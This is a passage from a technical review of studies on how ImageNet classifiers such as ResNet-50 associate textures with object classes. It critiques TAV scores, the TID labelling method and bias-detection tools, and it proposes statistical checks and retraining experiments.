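Hoak and colleagues computed their scores from PTD rather than DTD, and the rows for generated images may be more concentrated. Their plots have an axis labelled "Normalized TAV" that runs from 0 to 1, but they do not define the normalisation in the text. If it only rescales the finished scores, it does not correct the signs. Anyone reusing the scores would need to check the released code for how it scales the entropies and which logarithm it uses. The sensible pairs at the top of the published rankings do not show that the signs are correct, because two negative factors can also give a sensible pair a high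 score.

The usual remedy is to divide each entropy by its largest possible value. With $m$ objects and $n$ textures, the score becomes

$$TAV'_{ij} = PT_{ij}\left(1 - \frac{TH_i}{\ln m}\right) PO_{ij}\left(1 - \frac{OH_j}{\ln n}\right)$$

Every factor now lies between zero and one, and the base of the logarithm no longer matters if it is the same throughout. In the small table, where $m = 3$ and $n = 2$, the three highest scores become 0.44, 0.18 and 0.02, in the same order as before. With 1,000 objects and 56 textures, the score of the pair spread evenly over ten classes each way drops from 0.017 to 0.003.

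The row factor in this version hardly distinguishes focused textures from scattered ones. The maximum entropy for 1,000 objects is so large that a texture spread evenly over ten of them still has a factor of 0.67. The factor also depends on the number of classes, so scores from a 10-class classifier are hard to compare with those from a 1,000-class one. A stricter alternative is to replace $1 - TH_i$ with $e^{-TH_i}$, where $TH_i$ is in natural logarithms, and to treat the column in the same way. The factor is then 1 for a single class and $1/k$ for $k$ equal shares, however many classes there are.

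Every version also needs a rule for objects that the network never predicts for any texture image, because $PO$ is then zero divided by zero. The natural choice is to set those objects' scores to zero.

### Simpler scores

Much of what TAV does is possible with older and simpler statistics. The lift of a pair is its association rate divided by the share of all texture images that the network assigns to the object:

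$$\text{lift}_{ij} = \frac{PT_{ij}}{P_j}$$

A lift of 1 means the texture makes the object no more likely than usual. If all $n$ textures have the same number of images, the lift is $n$ times $PO$, and with DTD it cannot exceed 47.

The published top-three lists give only upper limits for $PO$ and lift on ResNet-50, because an object may also be predicted for textures where it is not in the top three.

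| Pair | Association rate | $PO$, at most | Lift, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| honeycombed, honeycomb | 0.731 | 0.56 | 26 |
| dotted, bib | 0.248 | 0.43 | 20 |
| paisley, velvet | 0.223 | 0.10 | 4.8 |
| honeycombed, velvet | 0.027 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

Lift shows the problem with velvet in units that are easy to explain. The network is at most about five times as likely to predict "velvet" for a paisley image as for a DTD image in general, and it is less likely than usual to predict it for a honeycombed image. Calculating the exact lift for dotted images and bibs requires the full table.

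Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of the lift, so it ranks the pairs in the same order as the lift does. It is zero when the lift is 1 and negative when the lift is below 1.

Both statistics fail for rare labels. If the network predicts "bassoon" for only one of the 5,640 images, and that image is veined, then all the bassoon predictions come from veined images and the lift is 47, the highest possible. TAV avoids this problem because it also multiplies by the association rate, which would be less than 0.01. The simplest fix for lift is to ignore pairs with fewer than some minimum number of images, such as ten. Another is to multiply the logarithm of the lift by the association rate, which still corrects for catch-all labels but gives little weight to rare ones.

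A permutation test checks whether a pair is stronger than chance would produce, which none of these scores can do alone. The researcher keeps the network's predictions, shuffles the texture labels among the images and fills in the table again. The network still predicts velvet as often as before, but any link between velvet and a particular texture is gone. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of values that arise without a real association. To allow for the table's 47,000 cells, the researcher records only the highest value in each shuffled table and accepts a pair in the original table if its value beats 95% of those. Lift is a poor statistic for this test because there is nearly always some class that the network predicted only once, which would make the highest value 47 in almost every shuffle. A better choice is the number of images above expectation, divided by its standard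 deviation, with a minimum count for rare labels.

An association can pass the test without being interesting. If the network labelled 4.6% of all images velvet, about 5 or 6 of 120 paisley images would get that label by chance. The actual number is about 27, so the pair would pass easily. The test is useful for discarding noise, while the lift and the association rate, with an interval, show how strong and how specific the remaining pairs are. Readers can understand a rate of 0.25 or "20 times as likely" directly, which they can't do with a TAV of 0.15.

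### The TAV rankings of eight networks

Hoak and colleagues computed TAV for 56 textures and 1,000 objects, or 56,000 pairs per network. They tested eight networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ResNet-152, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169, EfficientNet-B0, Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt. They resized and cropped the images as in the DTD study.

On ResNet-50, the highest-scoring pair is braided textures with knots, followed by spiraled with coils, wavy with wigs, waffled with waffle irons, and knitted with cardigans. These five pairs are among the highest-scoring for all eight networks, as are grid with window screens and pleated with gowns. Hoak and McDaniel recomputed the ResNet-50 scores for the 2025 revision of the PTD paper and again listed the pairs with knots, coils and wigs among the strongest.

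Velvet does not appear in the plot of top pairs for any of the networks, as one would hope from a score designed to deal with catch-all classes, though the change in images may also be part of the reason. Other broad classes remain. Window screen appears with grid, checkered, perforated and crosshatched textures on every network, and strainer appears with polka-dotted, dotted, freckled, studded and bubbly textures on DenseNet-169. A person would probably describe these as one association with meshes and another with small round marks, but TAV treats the 56 texture words as unrelated, so it cannot combine them.

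Stripes and zebras are not among the plotted pairs for any of the eight networks, although Hoak and colleagues use this pair to explain what a high TAV would mean. On ResNet-50, striped textures appear with chime, solar dish, radiator and pencil box instead. In the DTD table, zebra was the top object for striped images on both networks. One likely reason is that some of DTD's striped photographs show zebras. Colour may also play a part, because only one in eight PTD prompts specifies black and white. If the network associates zebras only with black-and-white stripes, including red, green and pastel stripes would reduce the rate to a fraction of its value. The network may still associate stripes with zebras, but that association is not among the strongest on this set of images.

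Polka-dotted and bib are one of the top pairs on ResNet-152, ConvNeXt and Inception-v3 but not on the other five networks. On ResNet-50, bib was the top object for polka-dotted photographs, but the plot pairs polka-dotted with strainer. Determining whether the bib association reflects the training photographs requires looking at those photographs.

Sampling error is a much smaller problem here than with DTD. If the images were independent, a rate of 0.248 on 6,480 images would have a 95% interval of about 0.01 either way. They are not quite independent, since each texture has only 864 different prompts and images from the same prompt tend to look alike. Counting each prompt as a single image widens the interval to 0.03 either way, which is still narrow. However, a larger collection does not remove consistent biases in the generator. ResNet-50, for instance, associates wavy textures with wig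 and with two long-haired dogs, the silky terrier and the briard, which suggests that many of the "wavy" images look like hair. If so, the high score is evidence about hair and wigs, and much weaker evidence about wavy patterns such as ripples in sand.

Agreement among the eight networks is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were trained on the same photographs and Hoak and colleagues tested them on the same generated images. A peculiarity in either set would affect all eight results. Disagreement is easier to interpret. Marbled textures appear with eel and brain coral on ResNet-50, paintbrush on ResNet-152 and ConvNeXt, cowboy boot on DenseNet-121 and carousel on DenseNet-169. Since the images and training data were the same, these differences must come from the networks themselves, including how they were trained, so an association found on one network may not hold for another.

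### Confidence and what it can establish

TAV does not account for confidence, so an image counts as one prediction of "knot" whether the network gave that class a probability of 12% or 99%. Hoak and colleagues therefore examined confidence separately, and they describe ResNet-50's most confident predictions, which number more than 25,000, as at or close to 100%.

The total doesn't show how many textures are involved. With 6,480 images per texture, 25,000 confident predictions could all come from four of the 56 textures. They could come mostly from a few textures with an obvious object, such as waffled and braided, or be spread across the whole collection. A table of the share of confident predictions for each texture would distinguish the two. Testing the network on other unfamiliar images, such as line drawings or random noise, would also help separate the effect of texture from the network's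 general tendency to be confident about things it has never seen.

Hoak and colleagues conclude from these results that texture alone is sufficient for confident classification. This is fair for the high-confidence images and the labels they received, provided that the images really contain only texture. It does not extend to the 93% of images with lower confidence. The results also can't show whether the classifications are accurate, because a picture of a bare texture has no correct object label.

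The association table does not show whether the network also needs the texture, because testing that requires images of objects without their usual texture. The high rate for honeycombs is therefore not enough evidence for Hoak and McDaniel's interpretation that the network relies mainly on texture, rather than colour or shape, for such classes. The network might recognise a honeycomb equally well from its amber colour or the wooden frame around it, but they did not test either possibility.

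Texture-object associations can also miss a texture that the network relies on. Hoak and McDaniel found that scaly images, which seemed to show fish and reptile scales, did not lead to any fish or reptile class. The most common label was honeycomb, at 13.5%. They suggest that the network may not have learned scales as a general texture for these animals, or that it depends more on their shape or colour. Another possibility is that the network uses scales but needs other features as well. Suppose that scales add 2 points to its score for a fish, that the fish's outline adds another 2, and that the score has to exceed 3 to beat the other classes. Scales alone would never produce the label, so the table would show no association. But a photograph of the fish with its scales smoothed away would score only 2, and the network would get it wrong.

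## Recognising unexpected associations and tracing them to the training images

Hoak and McDaniel sorted the associations in their DTD table by how strong they were and whether people would naturally connect the texture with the object. They discuss three of the four combinations, leaving out the weak, unexpected associations that fill nearly all of the table's 47,000 cells.

| Kind of result | Texture | Most common label | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 |
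|---|---|---|---|---|
| expected and strong | honeycombed | honeycomb | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| unexpected and strong | polka-dotted | bib | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| expected but absent | scaly | honeycomb, not a fish or reptile | 13.5% | 9.4% |

The honeycombed images are mainly a check on the method. If a network did not label pictures of hexagonal cells "honeycomb", something would probably be wrong with the images or the counting. The result is little help in understanding the training data, because a network would learn the same link from almost any collection of honeycomb photographs. The link between polka dots and bibs is more useful for this, since bibs don't need to have dots.

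The scaly images are harder to interpret. ResNet-50 most often labelled them honeycomb, followed by tile roof (7.1%) and wool (6.1%). ResNet-152 had the same top three labels. Roof tiles overlap much like scales, so the networks may well be responding to the pattern and associating it with the wrong object.

However, those three labels cover only 26.7% of the scaly images on ResNet-50. ImageNet has around fifty fish and reptile classes. If the network spread the other 88 images evenly over them, each class would get one or two, too few to appear in a top-three list. A researcher should therefore add up the rates for all related classes before concluding that an association is absent.

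The distinction between strong and weak associations is also imprecise. The paper uses the 13.5% rate for scaly images and honeycombs as an example of a missing association, but this rate is higher than the top rate of 15 other textures. It could equally count as an unexpected association of moderate strength.

### Deciding in advance what counts as expected

Hoak and McDaniel judged which pairs were expected themselves, and they describe no procedure for doing so before they saw the results. Hindsight could have influenced their judgements, because many pairs seem natural once pointed out. A later paper by Hoak and colleagues gives polka dots and shower curtains as an example of an unexpected pair, but people who have seen polka-dot shower curtains might expect it.

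Independent raters would be a sounder basis for judging which associations are unexpected. Researchers could adapt the design of *Salient ImageNet* (Singla and Feizi, 2021), which asked five crowd workers about each visual feature, required a written reason and a confidence rating, and took the majority answer. For textures, the raters would see the texture word, a few sample images and a definition of the object, but not the network's predictions. The list could mix the top texture-object pair for each of the 47 textures with 47 random pairs, so that raters cannot tell which pairs interest the researcher. At the ten cents per task that Singla and Feizi paid, five ratings for each of the 94 pairs would cost $47.

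The wording of the question put to workers matters a lot. In a first trial, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious feature as one that could disappear without changing the object's label. Workers then marked limbs as spurious for dogs, because a dog is still recognisable without them. For textures, it might be clearer to ask workers how many bibs out of 100 they would expect to have polka dots. Researchers could then compare the median answer with the share of bibs in the training photographs that have them.

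Rating only the strongly associated texture-object pairs cannot reveal associations that people expect but the network lacks. To find those, raters would have to list the objects that each texture brings to mind before anyone runs the network.

Text embeddings offer a cheaper alternative. CLIP turns a piece of text into a vector, and the similarity of two texts with vectors $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

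$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A researcher could rank all 1,000 object names by their similarity to "polka-dotted" and call a pair unexpected if the object ranks below, say, 100th. This method covers every cell in the table and gives the same answer each time. But pairs such as "waffled" and "waffle iron" would probably score high partly because they share a word.

CLIP has also learned associations from its own training images. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) cut 100 albatrosses out of their photographs and pasted them onto ocean and forest backgrounds. CLIP's average similarity score between the image and the word "albatross" was 0.281 with the ocean and 0.252 with the forest, although the birds were the same. If polka-dot bibs are common on the web, CLIP may likewise rate the pair as expected, and the researcher would overlook the kind of bias the search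 was meant to find. Having people rate a sample of pairs would show how serious this problem is.

### Why bibs?

Hoak and McDaniel found several dotted bibs in the training data but did not count them, so their finding is only weak evidence of a bias. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, so if 5% of the bibs had dots, there would be 65 such images and anyone browsing the class would soon find several. If 5% of shower curtains also had dots, they would be just as easy to find, and dots would not be evidence for one class over the other.

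The simplest alternative explanation is that some DTD photographs show bibs or baby clothes, which is easy to check by eye.

Another explanation is that ImageNet has no label for dotted cloth, so the network has no better class available. This explains why dotted images get an odd label, but not why the label is so often "bib", because ImageNet has classes for other soft goods. Shower curtain came second for dotted images, at 14.8%, and Windsor tie came second for polka-dotted ones, at 12.5%. Wallet was third for both. If all of these classes fitted equally well, the predictions should be more evenly spread.

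Colour could also play a part, if the dotted photographs tend to have the bright or pastel colours of baby things. Running the classifier on greyscale copies would test that.

The network might instead be responding to round shapes. A bib often has a rounded outline and a curved neck opening, and each dot is a circle. To test this, a researcher could replace the dots with squares of the same size and spacing, then try a single large disc on plain cloth. If squares lead to "bib" as often as dots do, roundness is not essential. If the single disc is enough to produce "bib", the association does not depend on repetition and so is not really with a texture.

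Finally, although "bib" is much less of a catch-all class than velvet, the network might still use it for printed cloth in general. The DTD table contains some evidence against this. Paisley and chequered images, many of which presumably also show printed cloth, do not have bib among their top three labels on either network. Banded images do, at 7.9% on ResNet-50 and 12.9% on ResNet-152, so bib may be linked to a small family of simple prints.

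None of these explanations rules out an excess of dotted bibs in the training data, and several could be true at once.

### Counting the dots, then training without them

To decide the matter, a study could start by counting how many training images show dotted cloth. The researcher would draw 300 images at random from the bib class and from each of several comparable classes, such as shower curtain, pillow, apron, handkerchief and Windsor tie. The researcher would define "dotted" before anyone looks at the images, for instance as at least ten round marks of similar size on the cloth. Raters should see only a crop of the cloth, so that they cannot tell which class it came from.

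Suppose that 60 of the 300 bibs have dots (20%) but only 15 of the 300 shower curtains (5%). For two shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ from samples of $n$ images each, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

$$p_1 - p_2 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

In this example, the difference is 15 percentage points, give or take about 5, so a sample of 300 would be large enough to detect an excess of this size.

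Even a modest excess can lead to a high association rate. Suppose dots appear in 20% of bib images, in 1% of the images in each of 100 other classes, and nowhere else. With 1,300 images per class, 260 dotted images show bibs and 1,300 show something else, so only one dotted image in six shows a bib. But each of the other classes accounts for less than 1% of the dotted images, so a classifier that could detect only dots would do best to answer "bib" every time. The association rate is therefore a poor guide to how common dotted bibs are.

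Counting can show that dots are over-represented among bibs, but testing whether this causes the association requires changing the training data and training the network again. The most direct change is to remove the dotted bibs. Because having fewer bib pictures could alone make the network predict "bib" less often, a second network should be trained with the dotted bibs kept and an equal number of randomly chosen plain bibs removed.

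Editing the dots out of the photographs would keep the number of pictures the same, but the editing software may leave traces, such as unusually smooth cloth, and the network could learn those as a new sign of a bib. The researcher could guard against this by editing cloth in other classes the same way.

Each version of the training data needs several networks with different random starting weights, because association rates can vary from one network to another. If the rate for dots and bibs falls from 25% to 5% when the dotted bibs are removed, but stays near 25% when the plain ones are removed, the training photographs are the likely cause. If the rate hardly changes in either case, colour, round shapes or one of the other explanations becomes more plausible. The rate might also fall while the rate for shower curtains rises by the same amount. That would suggest that the network predicts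 a cloth object because it has no suitable class, and that the training data determ ​ines which one.

A useful follow-up would be to retrain the classifier with dots added to 20% of the wallet images. If it then labels dotted images "wallet" instead of "bib", the researcher has shown that the share of dotted images in a class can control the label.

Removing dots from bib photographs and showing the edited photographs to the existing network takes much less work, but it tests something different, namely whether that network needs the dots to recognise a bib.

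### Searching ImageNet for hidden cues

The bib study starts from a specific suspicion, and nobody can run a study like it for every texture and class. Several projects have instead searched ImageNet broadly for spurious features, which are things that often appear with an object but are not part of it.

Singla and Feizi began with the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50. They used a robust network, one trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels, because units in such networks tend to respond to things people can recognise. A unit's contribution to a class score is its activation multiplied by its weight for that class. For each of 232 classes, they took the five units with the highest average contribution. They showed workers the five images that activated each unit most, with heatmaps of the relevant region, and asked whether the region was on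 the main object, on another object or in the background.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one. For space bar, miniskirt and seat belt, all five features were spurious. The researchers had picked classes with especially high or low accuracy, so that proportion is not an estimate for ImageNet as a whole.

For each feature, Singla and Feizi then collected the 65 training images of the class that activated the unit most. Workers compared the highest- and lowest-ranked of these images and agreed that the heatmaps marked the same thing in both for 152 of the 160 spurious features. This produced a large set of images with marked regions. The researchers added random noise to those regions to see which ones an ordinary ResNet-50 relied on. For drake (a male duck), noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, reduced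 accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on parts of the bird reduced it by at most 4.6. However, noise also adds fine-grained texture, so some of the drop may come from the noise rather than from the loss of the water.

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, set a stricter standard. They looked for spurious features that trigger a class even when the object is absent. Different units often respond to much the same pictures, so the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. They applied it to the units' contributions for the training images of one class at a time. This splits the score of class $k$ for an image $x$ into parts:

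$$f_k(x) = \sum_l \alpha_l(x) + \text{constant}$$

where $\alpha_l(x)$ is the part that comes from component $l$. One of the components for "hummingbird" responds to bird feeders, which are visible in 15% of the hummingbird training images.

For each of the 128 main components of a class, Neuhaus and colleagues started from a plain grey picture and changed its pixels to increase that component. They kept the ten components whose pictures the network most confidently assigned to the class. One researcher marked a component as spurious if the generated picture and the top training images showed something other than the class object, and the heatmaps were consistent with this. This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in total. A second person checked the 337 marked components and agreed on 322 of them, in 233 classes. Nobody rechecked the unmarked components, so it is unknown how many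 the first researcher missed.

To confirm the findings, Neuhaus and colleagues collected real photographs that show the cue without the object, 75 for each of 100 features. They accepted a photograph only if at least two of four networks assigned it to the object's class, so the collection cannot show how often a feeder alone leads to "hummingbird". In a small test without this filter, the robust network labelled 6 of 10 pictures of feeders as hummingbirds, 8 of 10 of canals and buildings as gondolas, and 7 of 10 of US flags as flagpoles.

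The same collection provides indirect evidence on whether odd labels arise only because the network has no better class to choose. The score is the probability that a photograph of the real object gets a higher probability for the class than a photograph of the cue alone, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. ViT-B, a transformer rather than a CNN, averaged 0.850 after training on the usual 1,000 classes. A version trained on the much larger set of classes in ImageNet-21K, which has separate classes for flags and bird feeders, averaged 0.931, and it still scored 0.917 after further training on the usual 1,000.

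By then the network could no longer output "flag", so most of the improvement probably came from what it had learned rather than from having a better label available. If dots behave the same way, the lack of a class for dotted cloth only partly explains the "bib" label. The comparison is imperfect, though, because ImageNet-21K also has many more pictures, and few if any of the 100 cues are textures.

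### ConceptScope

Both of these projects needed people to judge every feature. Choi and Lim automated this step with ConceptScope, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a long list of numbers, most of which have to be zero. Each number then tends to stand for one recognisable concept, such as a beach or a knitted fabric. The input is CLIP's internal description $z$ of one small patch of an image, and training minimises

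$$\|z - \hat{z}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c h_c$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the rebuilt description, $h_c$ is the activation of concept $c$ (never negative), and $\lambda$ controls how strongly the training favours zeros. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on ImageNet's training images. They discarded concepts that never activated strongly or that activated too often, which left 3,103 of 32,768. The language model GPT-4o named all of these for about $7.

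ConceptScope then sorts the concepts for each class. It compares CLIP's similarity score between the class name and the whole image, $s$, with the score after hiding the concept's region, $s_{\text{hidden}}$, and the score for that region alone, $s_{\text{only}}$. The alignment of a concept with a class is

$$A = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{s}{s_{\text{hidden}}} + \frac{s_{\text{only}}}{s}\right)$$

with each ratio averaged over images of the class. In one example from the class "freight car", the whole image scores 0.25. Hiding the train reduces the score to 0.20, while the train alone scores 0.27, which makes $A$ about 1.2. Concepts with high alignment for their class are targets, and the rest are context. A context concept counts as a bias if its average activation in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for the class's context concepts.

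Choi and Lim report an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class across ImageNet, SUN397 (scenes) and Food101 (foods). This number depends heavily on the cutoff. They computed alignment only for the 20 strongest concepts in each class. If 16 of those were context concepts and their activations followed a bell curve, about 16% of these 16, or 2.5 concepts, would exceed the cutoff in any dataset, however balanced it was. The cutoff also compares a concept with other concepts in the same class rather than with the same concept in other classes. For the bibs, it would compare dots with other things in bib pictures, but the important comparison is with dots on shower curtains and ties.

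Tests on datasets with known biases are more convincing. In the NICO++ dataset, each class appears mostly against one background, such as mammals among rocks. When ConceptScope picked ten test pictures for a background, 73% to 74% of them showed it, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method.

### Which of the cues are textures?

Nearly all the cues reported in these projects are objects, backgrounds or events. Singla and Feizi's examples include fingers for Band Aid, food for plates and tree branches for small birds. Neuhaus and colleagues found eucalyptus leaves for koalas and water jets for fireboats. Choi and Lim found necklaces on mannequins, gymnastics competitions for balance beams, and beaches in about 75% of the photographs of leatherback turtles.

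Neuhaus and colleagues and Choi and Lim both report graffiti on freight cars, a surface pattern that rarely repeats the way a texture does. Handwriting, which Neuhaus and colleagues linked to quills, is closer to a texture because a page of script is a fairly regular pattern of strokes. ConvNeXt-L, a large recent CNN, labelled more than 70% of their handwriting pictures "quill", although none showed a quill. Water and foliage also have repetitive surfaces, so a network may recognise them by texture even though people describe them as backgrounds. Cutting such pictures into squares and shuffling the squares would help show whether it does.

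All three methods could easily miss dots on bibs, because they separate the cue from the object by location, and a texture is in the same place as the object. All five of Singla and Feizi's workers said that a unit responding to the feathers of a ruffed grouse focused on the main object, so it counted as a legitimate feature. They might have said the same about dots on a bib, although their instructions gave graffiti on a freight car as an example of something that is not part of the object. Neuhaus and colleagues required the generated picture to show mainly an object that does not belong to the class. In ConceptScope, hiding the dots would also hide much of the bib, so the similarity to "bib" would drop and the dots might count as a target.

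ConceptScope is also less accurate for textures than for objects. Its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.57 on DTD and 0.83 on a collection of objects. Two captioning models did worse on DTD, at 0.38 and 0.40, partly because they tended to describe a dotted pattern as just a pattern.

ConceptScope's precision on DTD was 0.62 and its recall 0.57. If these figures held for bibs and 100 of the bib training images had dots, it would find 57 of them and wrongly flag about 35 others. That is accurate enough to suggest which classes to examine more closely, but a reliable count would still need people.

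### Reporting a suspected dataset bias

A report of a suspected bias should let readers check each step from the texture images to the training photographs.

1. Name the network, its weights and the version of the texture collection. Give the association rate with its interval, the number of images, and how much more often the label occurs for this texture than for the others.
2. Say who decided that the pair was unexpected, how they decided, and whether they had already seen the predictions.
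3. Repeat the measurement without images that show the object, in greyscale, and with the pieces of each image shuffled.
4. Count the texture in a random sample of the class's training images and in several comparable classes. Publish the definition, the sample sizes, the agreement between raters and the list of images.
5. List the other explanations and the result of any test that could rule them out.
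6. After retraining, report the association rate for every run, including the control runs.
7. Match the claim to the evidence. An association rate supports "this network associates dots with bibs". A comparison of training images can support "dots are over-represented among ImageNet's bibs". The claim that those photographs cause the association needs retraining with controls.

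## Identifying textures in real photographs

ImageNet's photographs have object labels but no texture labels. Hoak and colleagues therefore developed Texture Identification (TID), which uses the classifier's output to identify which of their 56 textures each photograph contains. They used it to argue that networks need the usual texture of a class to classify photographs accurately, and that unusual textures explain why networks misclassify a well-known set of photographs.

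TID depends on the classifier, which is a serious problem for both arguments. If the texture label varies with the prediction, correct and incorrect predictions will tend to get different texture labels even if the network doesn't use texture.

### How TID labels a photograph

The idea behind TID is that a photograph probably contains stripes if the network responds to it much as it responds to striped images. Each texture $i$ has a row of scores in the association table, $TAV_i$, with one score for each of the 1,000 object classes. The network's softmax output for a photograph $x$, written $p(x)$, is also a list of 1,000 numbers. TID chooses the texture whose row is most similar to the output:

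$$TID(x) = \arg\max_i \frac{p(x) \cdot TAV_i}{\|p(x)\|\,\|TAV_i\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. If no score is negative, it is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when they have no class in common.

In the small made-up table used earlier to explain the TAV, the scores for zebra, velvet and bib were 0.40, 0.01 and 0 for striped images, and 0, 0.04 and 0.15 for stained ones. Suppose the network gives a photograph a 70% probability of being a zebra, 20% of being velvet and 10% of being a bib. The similarity to the striped row is

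$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.40 + 0.2 \times 0.01}{0.735 \times 0.400} \approx 0.96$$

and the similarity to the stained row is only about 0.2, so TID labels the photograph "striped".

Dividing by the row's length lets a texture with weak associations rank first as easily as one with strong associations. It also cancels the TAV's row factor, $1 - TH_i$, unless that factor is negative, which would reverse the sign of every similarity for that texture.

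When the network puts nearly all the probability on one class $j$, the formula reduces to

$$TID(x) \approx \arg\max_i \frac{TAV_{ij}}{\|TAV_i\|}$$

The right-hand side now depends on the photograph only through the predicted class, so TID is a lookup table that gives each object class a fixed texture. In the small example, every photograph that the network confidently classifies as a zebra gets the label "striped", whether it shows a zebra, a striped sofa or a plain brown horse.

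When the network is less confident, classes other than the top one also affect the label. A photograph that the network scores as 75% velvet and 25% zebra gets the label "striped", because velvet is a catch-all class with low scores in both rows. TID can therefore carry more information than the predicted class alone, but only information already in the network's output.

### The comparison with human judgements

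To validate TID, Hoak and colleagues compared its answers with those of the ten graduate students mentioned earlier. According to the paper, each student judged 200 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, although the instructions in the appendix describe sets of 100. Each photograph came with four texture words, TID's answer and three chosen at random.

The students agreed with TID on 61% of the photographs, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. If they either recognised TID's texture or guessed at random, the share $r$ of photographs in which they recognised it satisfies $r + (1 - r)/4 = 0.61$, which gives $r = 48\%$.

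Agreement was over 90% for "hairy" and "fluffy" but only 13% for "cobwebbed". Hoak and colleagues describe the 13% as close to chance, but it is about half the chance rate. Unless that figure comes from very few photographs, the students were rejecting the word rather than guessing.

The instructions make the 61% harder to interpret. Students could choose several words if they saw several textures, and someone who picks two of the four at random will include TID's answer half the time. If those cases counted as agreement, the true chance rate is above 25%. When none of the words seemed to fit, students were to choose the most probable one using "the other information in the image". A student who sees a blurry dog and must choose from "hairy", "grid", "waffled" and "bubbly" will choose "hairy" without seeing any hair. TID may give the same answer just because the network recognised a dog.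 ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds, so this could account for much of the agreement.

The students called some snakes "swirly" that TID called "flecked". This disagreement doesn't show whether TID was responding to the snakes' patterns or only to their class, because a lookup table that converts snake classes to "flecked" would give the same result for a snake of any pattern.

A follow-up test could measure how much of the agreement comes from the object class by showing new raters only the name of the predicted class, such as "silky terrier", and the same four words. If they chose TID's word 61% of the time, the original result would not be evidence that TID detects anything beyond the class. If they chose it 40% of the time, the photographs would account for the other 21 percentage points.

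It would also help to report agreement separately for photographs that the network classified correctly and incorrectly. ResNet-50 is right on about 76% of the validation set. Suppose students agreed with TID on 72% of the correctly classified photographs and only at the chance rate of 25% on the others. The overall figure would be

$$0.76 \times 0.72 + 0.24 \times 0.25 \approx 0.61$$

So the published result is compatible with TID being no better than chance on misclassified photographs, and the paper's main conclusions depend on the texture labels of those photographs.

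### Accuracy and the dominant texture

Hoak and colleagues applied TID to all 50,000 validation photographs and defined each class's dominant texture as the one TID assigned most often to its photographs. Networks were far more accurate on photographs with their class's dominant texture than on the rest, by up to 66 or 67 percentage points (the paper gives both figures). For many classes, TID assigned the same texture to every photograph.

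They also grouped the photographs by class and texture and compared each group's share of its class with the network's accuracy on that group. All eight networks were more accurate on the larger groups. When they grouped the photographs by predicted class instead, they found a similar relationship with confidence. Networks were up to 40 points more confident when a photograph had the dominant texture of the predicted class.

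| Network | Correlation of group size with accuracy | Textures per true class | Correlation of group size with confidence | Textures per predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 4.13 | 0.63 | 3.08 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.63 | 3.42 | 0.60 | 2.53 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 2.84 | 0.59 | 2.10 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.63 | 3.60 | 0.64 | 2.62 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.66 | 3.39 | 0.65 | 2.42 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.57 | 3.42 | 0.56 | 2.68 |
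| Inception-v3 | 0.68 | 3.24 | 0.67 | 2.35 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.68 | 2.59 | 0.64 | 1.98 |

Hoak and colleagues conclude that accurate and confident classification requires the textures associated with the class. But a network that ignored texture could produce the same results.

Suppose a hypothetical network recognises zebras purely by their outline and classifies 76 of 100 zebra photographs correctly. TID labels 70 of those 76 "striped" and gives the other 6 another texture, because the network was less certain about them. The network assigns 6 of the 24 misclassified photographs to classes that TID also converts to "striped", and the other 18 to classes with other textures.

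| | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TID says "striped" | 70 | 6 | 92% |
| TID says something else | 6 | 18 | 25% |

The gap is 67 points, although stripes played no part in any of the predictions. I chose these numbers to

 match the published gap, but they are not extreme. If TID were a pure lookup table, all 76 correct photographs would get the label "striped", and the gap would be 93 points.

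Even meaningless labels would pass this test. Suppose someone splits the 1,000 object classes at random into 56 groups and labels each photograph with the group of its predicted class. In a class with 76% accuracy, every correctly classified photograph gets the label of the class's own group, and the misclassified ones rarely do. Accuracy would be over 99% among photographs with this dominant label and zero among the rest.

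The difference in confidence has a similar explanation. In the table with zebra, velvet and bib, any photograph with a zebra probability above 50% gets the label "striped". Only less confident zebra predictions can get the label "stained", because the other classes need enough probability to outweigh zebra. The labelling method therefore ensures that the photographs without the dominant texture are the less confident ones.

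The table also shows that larger ResNets and DenseNets have fewer textures per class. Hoak and colleagues suggest that larger networks may be less biased towards texture, because they rely on fewer textures, or more biased, because they associate each class strongly with a few. A simpler possibility is that larger networks make fewer mistakes, so fewer photographs are assigned the texture of a wrong class.

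A real texture effect is still possible. If networks rely on texture, they will misclassify photographs with an unusual texture more often, and TID will show a gap for that reason too. It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from this effect, but a placebo test would help, and it needs no new images or training. The researcher shuffles the object names in the association table, so that the "striped" row might have its high score at "teapot" instead of "zebra", and repeats the whole analysis many times. If the real table produces no larger gap than the shuffled ones, the gap is not evidence of a texture effect. A larger gap could reflect a texture effect, but it could also arise because similar objects, such as breeds of dog, share a texture and networks tend to confuse them.

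### Natural adversarial examples

Natural adversarial examples are unaltered photographs that networks misclassify, whereas an adversarial example is usually an image that someone has altered slightly to cause the error. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents a test set of 7,500 such photographs, called ImageNet-A, which covers 200 of ImageNet's classes.

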